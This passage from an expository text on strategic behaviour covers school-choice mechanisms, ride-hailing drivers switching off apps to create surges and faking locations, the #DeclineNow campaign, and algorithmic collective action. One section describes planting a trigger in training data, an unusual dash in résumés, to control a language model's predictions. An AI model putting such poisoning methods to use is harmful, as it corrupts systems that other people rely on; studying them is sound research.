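The neighbouring city of Cambridge continued to use immediate acceptance. In *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2014) studied five years of its kindergarten admissions, which involved 13 schools and about 400 children a year. Families could rank up to three programmes, and each child had priority at the two schools nearest home.

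The first test for manipulation compared families just inside and just outside the boundary where a school stops being one of a child's two nearest. Both groups should like the school about equally, but only those inside have priority. Families just outside were 5.75 percentage points less likely to rank the school first. At competitive schools the gap was 11.07 points among families who paid for school lunches, and 1.47 points among those who qualified for subsidised lunches and faced less competition for places. At a false boundary, where priority didn't change, the gap was 0.07 points. House prices showed no sign that families had chosen their homes to get priority.

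To estimate what families truly wanted, Agarwal and Somaini treated each list as a choice of lottery ticket. Suppose a family has a 30% chance at school X if it ranks X first and none if it ranks X second. It is certain of school Y if it ranks Y first, but has only a 50% chance if it ranks Y second. Write $u_X$ and $u_Y$ for the values of the two schools, and count no place as zero. A family that ranks Y first has shown that

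$$u_Y \ge 0.3\,u_X + 0.7 \times 0.5\,u_Y$$

which means that X is worth at most about 2.2 times as much as Y. A naive reading would conclude that the family prefers Y.

They estimated the real chances by repeatedly drawing samples of the submitted lists and rerunning the assignment with new lottery numbers. They then looked for the distribution of preferences that best explained the lists, measuring a school's value by how far families would travel to it. By these estimates, 82% of students got their stated first choice but only 72% got their true first choice. The difference comes from families who avoided ranking competitive schools.

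Officials often judge school assignment by the share of students who get their first choice, which England publishes every year. *Asymptotic Equilibrium Analysis of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) examines how misleading this measure can be, using a model with random rankings and priorities. If all students rank schools honestly, immediate acceptance gives about 63% of them their first choice, however many students there are. If each student instead submits the best ranking given what the others submit, the share who get their true first choice shrinks towards zero as the number of students grows. Deferred acceptance does at least as well in this model, but its share also shrinks towards zero. Real preferences and priorities are far from random, as the Cambridge figure of 72% suggests, so the model is more useful as a warning about the statistic than as a forecast.

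### Beijing: too much caution

In 1999, one neighbourhood of Beijing used immediate acceptance to assign children to four middle schools, with only a lottery to break ties between applicants. The best school had 63 seats and the weakest had 360. *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (Yinghua He, 2015) used parents' ranked lists, from data on 914 students, to study how well parents strategised. Its method allows for parents being wrong about their chances of admission. An earlier draft (2012) assumed only that parents avoid lists that would be bad whatever their chances, such as one that puts an unacceptable school first.

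Parents were overcautious and avoided ranking the best school first more often than was good for them. Richer and better-educated parents were no better at strategising, contrary to a common worry about manipulable rules, but they did have better alternatives outside the system.

A sincere family benefits when other parents rank schools cautiously, because it faces fewer rivals when it ranks the best school first. If the other parents kept behaving as they did in the data, switching to deferred acceptance would hurt the average sincere parent as much as an 8% increase in the distance to school would. About 27% of sincere parents would gain and 55% would lose. In the 2012 draft, the average loss was equivalent to tripling the distance, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size.

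But if every parent is either sincere or perfectly sophisticated, sincere parents gain on average from deferred acceptance as long as they make up less than 80% of the population. Even so, slightly more of them lose (42%) than gain (39%).

### Who gains from immediate acceptance

Pathak and Sönmez's *Leveling the Playing Field* formalized the case against immediate acceptance in 2008. In its model, some students are sincere and others are sophisticated, and each school has a strict order of priority. Sophisticated students do at least as well in their best equilibrium of immediate acceptance as they do under deferred acceptance. In that equilibrium, a student also does at least as well by being sophisticated as by being sincere. In the three-school example, student 2 gets B if sophisticated, but loses it to a student with lower priority if sincere.

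The same example shows that a sincere student can do better under immediate acceptance. If everyone is sincere, student 3 gets B under immediate acceptance but only C under deferred acceptance. Student 3's gain comes at the expense of another sincere student.

Defenders of immediate acceptance reply that it can reveal how strongly families care. The earlier example of three users who all wanted the morning slot also applies if the slots are schools A, B and C. Two families value the schools at 10, 1 and 0, and the third values them at 10, 9 and 0. If only a lottery separates the families, deferred acceptance amounts to letting them choose in random order. As before, this is worse on average for all three than giving the third family B and tossing a coin to decide which of the others gets A.

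Under immediate acceptance, the families can reach that better arrangement through their own choices. The third ranks B first and is certain to get it, while the other two compete for A. No family would do better by changing its list. The third would expect 6.3 instead of 9 if it ranked A first, and either of the others would expect 0.5 instead of 5 if it ranked B first. By giving up a chance at A, the third family shows that it values B almost as much, which it couldn't show in an honest ranking.

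A 2011 paper led by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu proved a general version of this for families who all rank the schools in the same order and have no priorities. It also showed that sincere families can gain too, because sophisticated ones leave the popular schools to them. The disagreement with Pathak and Sönmez therefore depends largely on the priorities. When priorities are strict, families have no lottery chances to trade off, and sophisticated families mostly protect places that would otherwise go to somebody else. When many applicants are tied, everybody can benefit if some give up a chance at one school to secure a place at another.

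Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) proved in *Playing on a Level Field* that sincerity can be an advantage when a lottery breaks ties. Suppose families X and Y both value school A at 10 and school B at 8. A has one seat and B has two, and two other families want only B. Everyone knows that X is sincere and will rank A first. If Y also ranks A first, it has a half chance of A and no chance of B, for an expected value of 5. If Y ranks B first, three families compete for two seats, so Y expects two-thirds of 8, or about 5.3. Y therefore ranks B first, and X is certain to get A. If X were known to be sophisticated, there would be another equilibrium in which Y ranks A first and X ranks B first.

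The advantage depends on what others believe about X. If those beliefs stayed the same, X could never lose by being sophisticated, so the advantage matters most for groups that everyone expects to be honest. Babaioff and colleagues also proved that in large random markets, among both sincere and sophisticated students, a constant fraction prefer immediate acceptance and another constant fraction prefer deferred acceptance. A district therefore can't tell from theory alone which group a change of rule would help.

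Field estimates also differ. In Cambridge, if families strategise optimally, the average student prefers immediate acceptance by the equivalent of 0.08 miles (about 130 metres) of travel. The advantage shrinks if families misjudge their chances, and it reverses if they are all truthful. In a version of the model with both sincere and sophisticated families, Agarwal and Somaini estimated that about a third were sincere, and these also preferred immediate acceptance on average. They gained priority at their favourite schools because sophisticated families stayed away. Babaioff and colleagues report a similar pattern in Barcelona but the opposite in Amsterdam, where students did better under deferred acceptance. The 130-metre gain is small, and none of the Cambridge figures includes the time parents spend finding out how popular each school is.

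A district has limited room to keep the benefit by favouring eager applicants under a strategy-proof rule. One way to favour them is to adjust priorities, as Taiwan does by deducting points from a student's exam score according to how low the student ranks a school. Eguchi (2026) proved in *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice* that a strategy-proof rule with such adjustments gives the same results as ordinary deferred acceptance without them, provided that ranking a school higher never harms a student's priority there and the final assignment respects the adjusted priorities. Echenique and Pereyra (2026) found in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* that a planner can offer some bonus for a high ranking when each school holds its own lottery. A student who misreports under deferred acceptance then gives up a real chance at a preferred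 school, and the bonus must be too small to make up for that loss.

### Mistakes under deferred acceptance

The comparisons in Cambridge and Beijing assume that everyone would rank schools honestly under deferred acceptance. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found direct evidence against that assumption in admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which adopted a version of the rule in 2014. Applicants ranked funded and unfunded places at the same programme separately. Funding was prestigious and came with no conditions, so hardly anyone could have preferred the unfunded place. The organisers told applicants in many ways that honest ranking was the best strategy.

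Of 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a programme that also offered funded ones, 137 (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because this test can't detect someone who moves a favourite programme down the list. The study later appeared as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*.

Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make this mistake, which did not affect their outcome, but some other applicants lost funding they would otherwise have received. Hassidim and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people misunderstood the rule. An applicant might think that asking for money makes a programme less willing to admit them, as it could in an ordinary application. Expecting rejection also seems to encourage misreporting. In a laboratory experiment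 in which people chose prizes in order of priority, nearly 30% of the lists misstated people's preferences, and a signal of low priority made people more likely to misreport.

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), 324 parents and 216 students competed for places at seven imaginary schools, with £55 for getting their favourite. Only 26% of parents ranked the schools truthfully under deferred acceptance, although 88% of participants passed a test of how the assignment rule they were given worked. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the result. Earlier experiments found truthful rates from 16% to over 90%, so the 26% depends heavily on the experiment's design.

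Under deferred acceptance, parents never gained by misreporting, but their misreports rarely changed the outcome either. Freer and colleagues consider this low sensitivity to misreports a second kind of protection, separate from strategy-proofness. They also tested a rule that ignores priorities and minimises the average rank of students' assigned schools. Its average rank was 2.35, compared with 2.84 under deferred acceptance. However, misreports changed the outcome more often, and half of the students had justified envy.

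Strategy-proofness also does not stop people from omitting schools that they expect to reject them. These omissions hurt them only when that expectation is wrong.

### Short lists, known odds and appeals

Many districts also weaken the guarantee by limiting how many schools a family can rank. A family that can rank only three has to consider its chances of admission, because choosing three popular schools could leave it without a place. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) names Chicago, Finland, Ghana, Singapore and Turkey among the places that have had such limits.

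*Constrained School Choice and the Demand for Effective Schools* (Beuermann and Pariguana, 2026) reports that when Barbados let parents list fewer schools, they left out the most selective ones. The final assignments hardly changed, but the lists became misleading evidence of what parents wanted. An analyst who took them at face value would conclude that, after accounting for the quality of a school's pupils, parents didn't care how much the school improved exam results and later wages. An analysis that allows for parents omitting schools they thought were out of reach shows that they do care. This undermines one of Boston's reasons for wanting honest lists, because officials who use the lists to decide which schools to expand could choose the wrong ones. Removing the limit may not be enough, since *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) notes that college applicants in Chile left out programmes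 that seemed unattainable even when they had room to list them.

New York removed its limit of 12 schools per application list for children starting in autumn 2025. Since 2022, it has also told families their lottery numbers before applications are due. *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'* (Gould, 2026) describes a mother who toured 27 high schools in six weeks after her daughter drew a number near the end of the line. The mother had to start by asking "What schools can she get into?" rather than what she wanted in a school. No family can rank all of the more than 400 schools, so each still has to choose which to list, either alone or with advice from a parents' group or a language model.

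Knowing its lottery number helps a family use its list well, but when every family knows its number, families as a group can be worse off. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026) explain why in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, using a model where each student applies to one school. Suppose two students compete for one seat at school X and one at school Y. The first values X at 55 and Y at 45, and the second values X at 95 and Y at 5. If neither knows the lottery result, the first applies to Y, because a half chance of X is worth only 27.5, and the second gets X. Their total is 140. If both know the result and the first has the better number, the first takes X and gains 10, while the second loses 90. This happens half the time, so the average total falls to 100. Simulations with longer lists showed the same effect, but with other combinations of preferences, revealing the numbers helped.

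Appeals also change families' incentives. About 50,000 families in England appeal against their school assignment each year, and roughly one in five succeeds. A family can appeal only against a school that it ranked and that rejected it, so it has a reason to rank an ambitious choice above a safe one. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, showed that this makes immediate acceptance less manipulable. They also showed that its equilibrium assignments can then be better for some students, and worse for none, than those deferred acceptance produces when families rank honestly. In their experiment, appeals led participants to rank schools more truthfully under immediate acceptance but had almost no effect under deferred acceptance. About 60% of the efficiency gain under immediate acceptance came from the changed rankings, before anyone had won an appeal.

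Chile is considering changing schools' priorities rather than the assignment rule. A government bill of June 2026 would let oversubscribed schools opt into "mutual choice", under which they could consider academic merit, and would keep the lottery for the others, according to La Prensa Austral's *¿Se acaba la tómbola?* (2026). The lower house passed the bill in August, as CNN Chile's *Cámara aprobó reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* reported. On 22 October, Carmona (2026) reported in *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso* that the Senate's education committee had approved it in general and sent it to the full chamber. Supporters want admission to depend more on effort and less on luck. But if schools decide whom to prefer, they can also misreport their preferences, and no rule that always prevents justified envy is strategy-proof for schools that admit several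 students each.

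## Drivers who withhold supply or fake their location

School assignment uses lists that families submit once a year, whereas a ride-hailing company uses drivers' phones to track how many cars are available minute by minute. A driver can therefore change the data by switching off the app.

### How surge pricing measures supply

An Uber fare has two parts, as Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, set out:

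$$p = p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{surge}}(D, S)$$

The base cost is a fixed fee plus charges for the trip's time and distance. The surge fee depends on demand $D$ and supply $S$, and it rises when riders outnumber available drivers. A higher fare should lead some riders to wait and more drivers to come to the area.

Supply here means drivers who are free and have the app on, so the pricing rule doesn't distinguish a driver who has gone home from one parked outside the terminal with the app off. Drivers normally lose work by switching the app off, but they can switch it back on in seconds. If they then accept a ride before the surge fee adjusts, they can collect a fee that their own absence helped create.

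In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told the television station WJLA that they coordinated to raise fares. They knew when planes were due, and about five minutes before a landing they all switched off their apps. When the surge had risen to $10, $12 or sometimes $19, they switched back on to take the higher fares. Youn and Theodorou (2019), in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, reported the companies' replies. Lyft said such behaviour broke its rules and drivers could lose their accounts for it. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

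Price records from the airport support the drivers' account. Schröder and colleagues tracked the fare from the airport to Washington's Union Station and used the seats on arriving planes as a measure of demand. In the evening, once traffic had cleared, the base cost stayed level but the surge fee kept jumping and falling back. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the surge fee had no apparent correlation with arrivals, even after allowing for a delay. This fits a shortage created by drivers better than a rush of passengers, although if drivers had timed every switch-off to a landing, there should have been some correlation too. Uber had by then capped the surge fee in response to the news reports, so the spikes continued but all reached the same height.

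### The interviews and the drivers' forum

The practice predates 2019. By then, Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson had interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople. In an exchange quoted by Warwick Business School, where two of them worked, one driver told the others to "stay logged off until surge". When a second warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week.

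*How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (Solman, 2017) reports that researchers grouped drivers' responses to the software into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. Drivers swapped theories about how the system worked, and many also used rival apps and took whichever ride came first. Some avoided UberPOOL, in which several passengers share a car, by accepting the first passenger and then logging off so that the app could not add another. One driver said that UberPOOL requests stopped coming after he had ignored them for two or three days, which suited him.

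The study gives good evidence of what drivers tried and why, but not of how often it worked. Forum posts may include boasts. Zalmanson later described the findings to Youn and Theodorou as "some incidents" in which drivers tried to coordinate, and added that only Uber could identify an artificial surge with near certainty.

### A game with two drivers

Schröder and colleagues use a small game to show when a joint switch-off can hold together. Two drivers compete for an average of $D$ customers, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. If $S$ drivers are online, the fare is

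$$p(S,D) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{base}} & \text{if } S \ge D \\[4pt] p_{\text{base}} + p_{\max}\,\dfrac{D-S}{D} & \text{if } S < D \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest possible surge fee, which applies when nobody is online. Each driver either stays on or switches off briefly and then returns to collect the higher fare. If both make the same choice, they share the customers equally. If only one switches off, the other is sure of a customer, and the driver who returns gets only what is left.

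Suppose $D$ is 1.5, the base fare is 10, and demand is inelastic, meaning that riders still want a ride when the fare rises. Drivers who make the same choice each have a 75% chance of getting a customer. A driver who switches off alone has a 50% chance. The table gives expected earnings for two values of the maximum surge fee.

| Drivers' choices | Fare, maximum surge 10 | Earnings | Fare, maximum surge 4 | Earnings |
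|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 10 | 7.50 each | 10 | 7.50 each |
| One on, one off | 13.33 | on 13.33, off 6.67 | 11.33 | on 11.33, off 5.67 |
| Both off | 20 | 15 each | 14 | 10.50 each |

With a maximum of 10, "both on" is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches off alone earns 6.67 instead of 7.50. "Both off" is also an equilibrium, because a driver who stays on alone earns 13.33 instead of 15. Which one happens depends on how much the drivers trust each other. Switching off is worthwhile for a driver who thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same. That much trust is easy to reach at an airport where the same drivers wait together every evening.

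With a maximum of 4, "both on" is the only stable outcome. If both drivers switched off, each would earn 10.50 instead of 7.50, but either could then earn 11.33 by staying on while the other was off, so an agreement to switch off would not hold. In this example, such an agreement begins to hold at a maximum of 6. Above 15, a driver earns more by switching off whatever the other driver does, so "both off" is the only stable outcome.

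A low enough cap on the surge fee can therefore solve the problem only when there are too few customers for both drivers. With two customers for two drivers, neither driver risks losing a ride, and "both off" is the only equilibrium however low the cap is.

Elastic demand can make a cap backfire. Schröder and colleagues let the number of customers shrink as the fare rises:

$$D' = D\,\bigl(1 - \delta\,(p - p_{\text{base}})\bigr)$$

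Suppose $D$ is 2 and each extra dollar drives away 3% of riders, so $\delta$ is 0.03. With a maximum surge of 10, if both drivers switch off, the fare rises to 20 and 30% of riders leave, so each driver can expect to earn 14. A driver who stays on alone is certain of a customer at 15, so one of them stays on. The other still switches off, because returning for the remaining riders brings in 10.50, compared with 10 if both are on. With a maximum surge of 4, if both switch off, the fare rises only to 14 and 12% of riders leave, so each driver can expect to earn 12.32. Both then switch off, because staying on alone would bring in 12.

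The cap has turned a partial shortage into a complete one, because it keeps the fare from rising so high that drivers lose too many riders. But riders in this example still pay slightly less, 14 instead of 15, and slightly fewer of them give up. Schröder and colleagues conclude that caps are ineffective and may do the opposite of what regulators want, but they judge caps by the drivers' incentive to cause shortages. A regulator who cares mainly about fares might still want one. Schröder and colleagues instead suggest shared rides, which reduce the number of cars that riders need, and better public transport, which gives riders an alternative when the fare rises.

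The game also suggests a remedy in the pricing software. Drivers profit only because they can accept a ride before the fare responds to their return. Lowering the surge fee as soon as they reappeared would remove that profit, but honest drivers would find it harder to plan around a fare that changed so quickly.

### Price patterns in 59 urban areas

The game is not specific to Washington, so Schröder and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. In June 2019 they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. The routes started at 63 airports, 23 convention centres, 12 railway stations and 39 other city locations, and the prices were updated every 2 to 30 seconds.

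For each route, they subtracted the base cost from the fare and divided the remaining surge fee by the base cost. They then measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. Traffic shifts slowly and changes the ratio only a little, whereas a surge that starts or stops changes it a lot. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the changes, a narrow one for traffic and a wide one for surges. The width of the surge curve shows how strong the surges are, and its share of the total shows how often they happen.

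Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surge activity. San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges. Six locations resembled Reagan National, with strong, frequent surges, especially in the evening: Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two places in New York. A similar pattern appeared in a simulation of 160 drivers who switched off whenever it served their joint interest. Fares rose steadily during the rush hour, when nobody needed to switch off, and spiked repeatedly at quieter times.

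The price data can't show that drivers at those six locations colluded, because they don't record who was online. A pricing algorithm that overreacts to ordinary changes in a small pool of drivers could presumably produce similar spikes. The method also bases its idea of an artificial surge on a single confirmed site, and covers only three to seven days at each location. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that some surges at these locations may not be artificial. Their results are most useful for deciding where a regulator or company should examine records of when drivers went online and offline.

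### Refusing trips

A driver can also gain alone by turning down certain trips. Until about 2019, Uber's surge pricing was multiplicative, so a surge of 2 doubled the driver's pay for the whole trip, even if the surge ended a minute into the trip. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) shows why this rewards drivers for refusing short trips during a surge.

Suppose a driver normally earns $0.50 a minute, but a surge doubles the pay for any trip that starts in the next ten minutes. A request comes in for a ten-minute trip, which pays $10. If the driver accepts and then works at the normal rate, they earn $27.50 over the next 45 minutes. If they refuse and get a 40-minute trip five minutes later, they earn $40. If no such trip comes, they earn $20 from 40 minutes of normal work. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a long trip is above about 38%.

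Under additive surge, the driver gets the normal rate plus a flat amount. Doubling the normal rate adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one, so if the two are equally common, a flat $12.50 costs the company the same. The short trip now pays $17.50, and a driver who accepts it earns $35 over the 45 minutes. The long trip pays $32.50, so a driver who refuses the short one earns less even if the long one is certain to come.

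Outside a surge, a driver can instead earn more by refusing long trips, because a long trip at the normal rate may keep them busy when the next surge begins.

Garg and Nazerzadeh derived payments under which a driver does best by accepting every trip. For a trip of length $\tau$, they take the form

$$w(\tau) = m\,\tau + z\,q(\tau)$$

where $m$ and $z$ are constants that differ between surge and normal periods, and $q(\tau)$ is the chance that conditions will have switched from one to the other by the end of the trip. This chance rises quickly with the length of short trips and then levels off, so during a surge the second term is nearly the same for most trips. That is why a flat addition works well as an approximation. Like a VCG payment, the formula is built on what somebody gives up, in this case the driver's other chances of work.

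The flat addition underpays long trips when a surge pays far more than normal work, and multiplicative pay does better when a surge lasts most of the day. If surges are lucrative enough, drivers will turn down some trips in normal periods to wait for one, whatever the payment rule for those periods.

Hamid Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California. The paper's acknowledgments include Uber's driver pricing team, and Uber drew on the paper's theory for the additive surge it introduced. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the choice of question reflects Uber's interest in having drivers accept every trip.

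The test with real trips used public data on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers in early 2017 from another company, the nonprofit RideAustin in Texas. Garg and Nazerzadeh matched each driver who accepted a trip with another who was free nearby, and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplicative surge, drivers who accepted short trips would often have earned more by refusing them, even when the surge was high. Garg and Nazerzadeh then recalculated the fares with flat additions that cost the same in total. Trips of every length became more valuable as the surge rose, and short trips during high surges gained about $15 an hour. Because this was a simulation, it doesn't show how drivers would have responded to the new fares.

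When a driver refuses a trip, the rider waits longer and the unwanted trip goes to a driver who is less strategic or less well informed. Companies have tried to prevent this by hiding the destination until pick-up, but some drivers phone ahead to ask, or cancel when they arrive. If a company pays more for unpopular trips, it can show drivers the destination without losing those trips.

Additive surge does not stop drivers from switching off their apps together. The drivers at Reagan National described their surges in dollars, which suggests they were already paid this way. A rule that removes an individual's incentive to cheat may still leave a group with one, as with VCG and teams that collude.

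### Faking a location

Ride-hailing drivers at airports commonly queue in a waiting area and get trip offers in order of arrival. A driver who fakes their location can join the queue from home. In a notice to drivers at Seattle–Tacoma airport, Uber listed GPS manipulation, disabling one's location, and staying in the queue for reasons other than accepting trips as examples of fraud. Drivers get a warning, then a final notice, and then lose their accounts. Honest drivers can also lose their accounts if their phones report the wrong location. The notice gives no figures on how common faking is.

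Workers have also faked their location without tampering with the software. Drivers for Amazon Flex, the company's delivery service, hung phones in trees and synchronised them with their own to get offers that depended on location. The phones in the trees reported their position accurately while the drivers were somewhere else. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) includes this among 30 cases of people using a platform's technology against it.

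A joint switch-off raises fares for all drivers, including those who don't take part, but faking a location to get ahead in a queue creates no extra work or pay. It only moves one driver ahead of others, and the rider may have to wait for a car that is not where the app shows it. Honest drivers therefore have good reason to want the company to detect fake locations.

### The drivers' case

The drivers who spoke to WJLA said they manipulated surges because their pay no longer covered their expenses. One accused Uber of taking 35% to 40% of the fare. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the practice and called it a way to "make enough money to cover their basic needs" within the companies' terms. Lyft replied that most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour.

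Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because the companies hold the data. But people in Britain have a legal right to copies of their personal data, and *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers who had requested theirs. In early 2023, Uber began to introduce dynamic pricing in Britain, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

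After the change, Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but its median cut rose to 29%, and it took more than half of the fare on some trips. Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on them. Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a request, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation and don't subtract the cost of fuel, insurance and maintenance. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

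Binns and colleagues also tested whether past trips still predicted pay. A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on 2023. They conclude that drivers' knowledge of when and where to work had lost much of its value. The 2022 model's failure looks like a fragile result, since a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 reasonably well. A model trained on trips from 2023 also predicted pay in 2024 well, so the new system was regular enough to learn, at least for someone with the pooled records of many drivers.

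The drivers in this study were volunteers and may have had more complaints than most. Demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so dynamic pricing may not have caused the whole fall in pay. The loss of information is more certain. A driver who can't see the fare can't tell whether the company's cut is fair, and Zalmanson thinks this sense of facing a black box is part of why drivers game the system. Separating pay from fares may also weaken the tactic, since a surge that drivers create no longer has to raise their pay.

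### #DeclineNow

In 2019, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers for the American food delivery company DoorDash, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, DoorDash seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more, such as an extra $0.25. They asked drivers to decline every order that paid less than $7. Many orders were worth refusing anyway. A report cited by Sigg and colleagues, based on just over 200 drivers' records, found that almost a third of orders paid less than the basic cost of delivering them.

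A driver who declines alone only raises the pay of whoever gets the order next. Sigg and colleagues modelled how many have to join before members benefit. In the model, the company offers each order to a random free driver, starting at $4 and adding $0.25 after each refusal. Members hold out for $7, which takes 12 refusals, while everyone else accepts any offer. A member therefore gets the order only if all 13 offers go to members. If members make up a share $q$ of the free drivers, this happens with probability

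$$q^{13}$$

The chance is about 1 in 8,000 when half of the free drivers are members, about 25% when 90% are, and about 51% when 95% are.

A small campaign can still work despite these numbers, because $q$ is the members' share of the drivers who are free, which depends on how busy the non-members are. If there are fewer drivers than the orders require, non-members are always out on deliveries, so the remaining orders can only go to members, who get their $7. With two deliveries an hour, each member earns $6 an hour more than a non-member, and nobody gains by staying out of the campaign.

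If there are too many drivers, non-members do better than members. They take the orders first, often at a price that members' refusals have already raised. Suppose 60 drivers are working and 30 could handle every order. If half of them join, the other half can do all the work. Well over half have to join before membership pays, and the share needed rises with the surplus of drivers. In this model, drivers as a whole always earn more with the campaign, but in a crowded market most of the gain goes to non-members. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer are competing at any time.

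The model assumes that DoorDash's algorithm works as the drivers believe, with the company continuing to raise its offer and never penalising refusals. The number of orders per hour is a guess. The model is therefore more useful for showing how much oversupply matters than for estimating what any real campaign earned.

### How large a group must be when the platform learns

A group can be much smaller if the platform learns its rule from users' data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the people whose data train a model. Members all add the same unusual signal to their data, and pair it with the label they want the model to learn. The aim is for the model to give that label to anyone who later uses the signal. If the model is the best possible fit to its training data, the success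 rate $S$ is at least

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

where $\xi$ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, and $\Delta$, at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data link it to a different label. (The bound is lower for imperfect models, and Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in 2024.)

The critical mass is the smallest group that can reach a given success rate. Suppose the group wants to succeed 90% of the time and $\Delta$ is 1. If one in 10,000 ordinary records contains the signal, about 0.1% of users are enough. If one in 100 contains it, the group needs about 9%. The signal's rarity matters most, because hardly any other data contradict the group when the signal is rare.

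Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that predicted each person's skills. Members of the group inserted an unusual dash every 20 words in their résumés. When they could also change the skill labels in the training data, fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the total, were enough to control the predictions. When they could change only the text, the group needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label. The model then reliably included that label among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first.

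#DeclineNow differs from the résumé case because non-members can take the orders that members refuse, whereas non-members' résumés don't contain the unusual dash and so don't weaken its effect. Dispatch falls between the two. Drivers who repeatedly switch off their apps could shift the value estimates in a system like Lyft's, but those estimates also depend on the trips of every other driver in the area, and drivers have no equivalent of a dash that nobody else uses.

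Small groups also have to be well organised. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which one member in ten made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which four in ten did. Groups can also obstruct each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), the success rate of a group that succeeded almost every time on its own fell to nearly 25% when another group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derived guarantees that a group can calculate while knowing little about the others. The result depends on the groups' sizes and on how closely their goals agree.

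Someone still has to find it worthwhile to join. If membership costs $c$ and outsiders enjoy a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit $S(\alpha)$, joining pays when

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If membership costs $2 an hour and outsiders get 60% of the benefit members get, the group must be large enough to bring each member more than $5 an hour. Hardt and colleagues point out that a group above that size sustains itself, because everyone does better inside than outside. Below that size, organisers need money, loyalty or social pressure to keep people in. Loyalty and social pressure are strong among drivers who wait in the same airport car park.

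### When withholding is bargaining

On 8 May 2019, days before the Reagan National report, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world switched off their apps for some or all of the day to protest against low pay and poor conditions. They announced what they were doing, gave up their earnings while offline, and were truly unwilling to work on those terms. The airport drivers switched off their apps for only a few minutes and intended to work during that time, so they misled the pricing system about how many cars were available.

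#DeclineNow is closer to the strike. Its members publicly named a price and turned down work that paid less. A member might privately have taken a $5 order, so the refusals overstate what each would accept alone, but this is true of almost any collective bargaining. Customers have normally paid before the first driver declines, so the extra pay presumably comes out of DoorDash's share at first, although their food arrives later and the company may raise its fees in time.

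Riders paid for the switch-off at the airport. In the game with inelastic demand and a maximum surge of 10, it raises the drivers' combined earnings from 15 to 30, and the extra 15 comes entirely from passengers. True welfare hardly changes, because the same people still travel and money only moves from riders to drivers. Whether that is fair depends on who they are, and a badly paid driver may well need the money more than a business traveller does. With elastic demand, welfare falls because some riders give up trips that were worth more to them than they cost to provide. The harm is greatest late at night, after the last train has gone, when the people with the least money are the first to be priced out.

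Withholding is therefore easiest to defend as bargaining when drivers do it openly, they refuse work they are prepared to lose, and the company that sets their pay bears the loss. A company that wants to discourage withholding that doesn't meet these conditions could give drivers a way to negotiate and show them how it divides each fare. Drivers at Reagan National, for example, could change the fare in five minutes but had no say in their pay.

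## Changing one's data to satisfy a learned rule

The freelancers in the last section needed many members to change what a platform learned, but a person who faces a finished rule can act alone and needs only to know what it rewards. For example, children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who find out can then fill the attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model in which people change their data in response to a learned rule.

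### The allocator moves first

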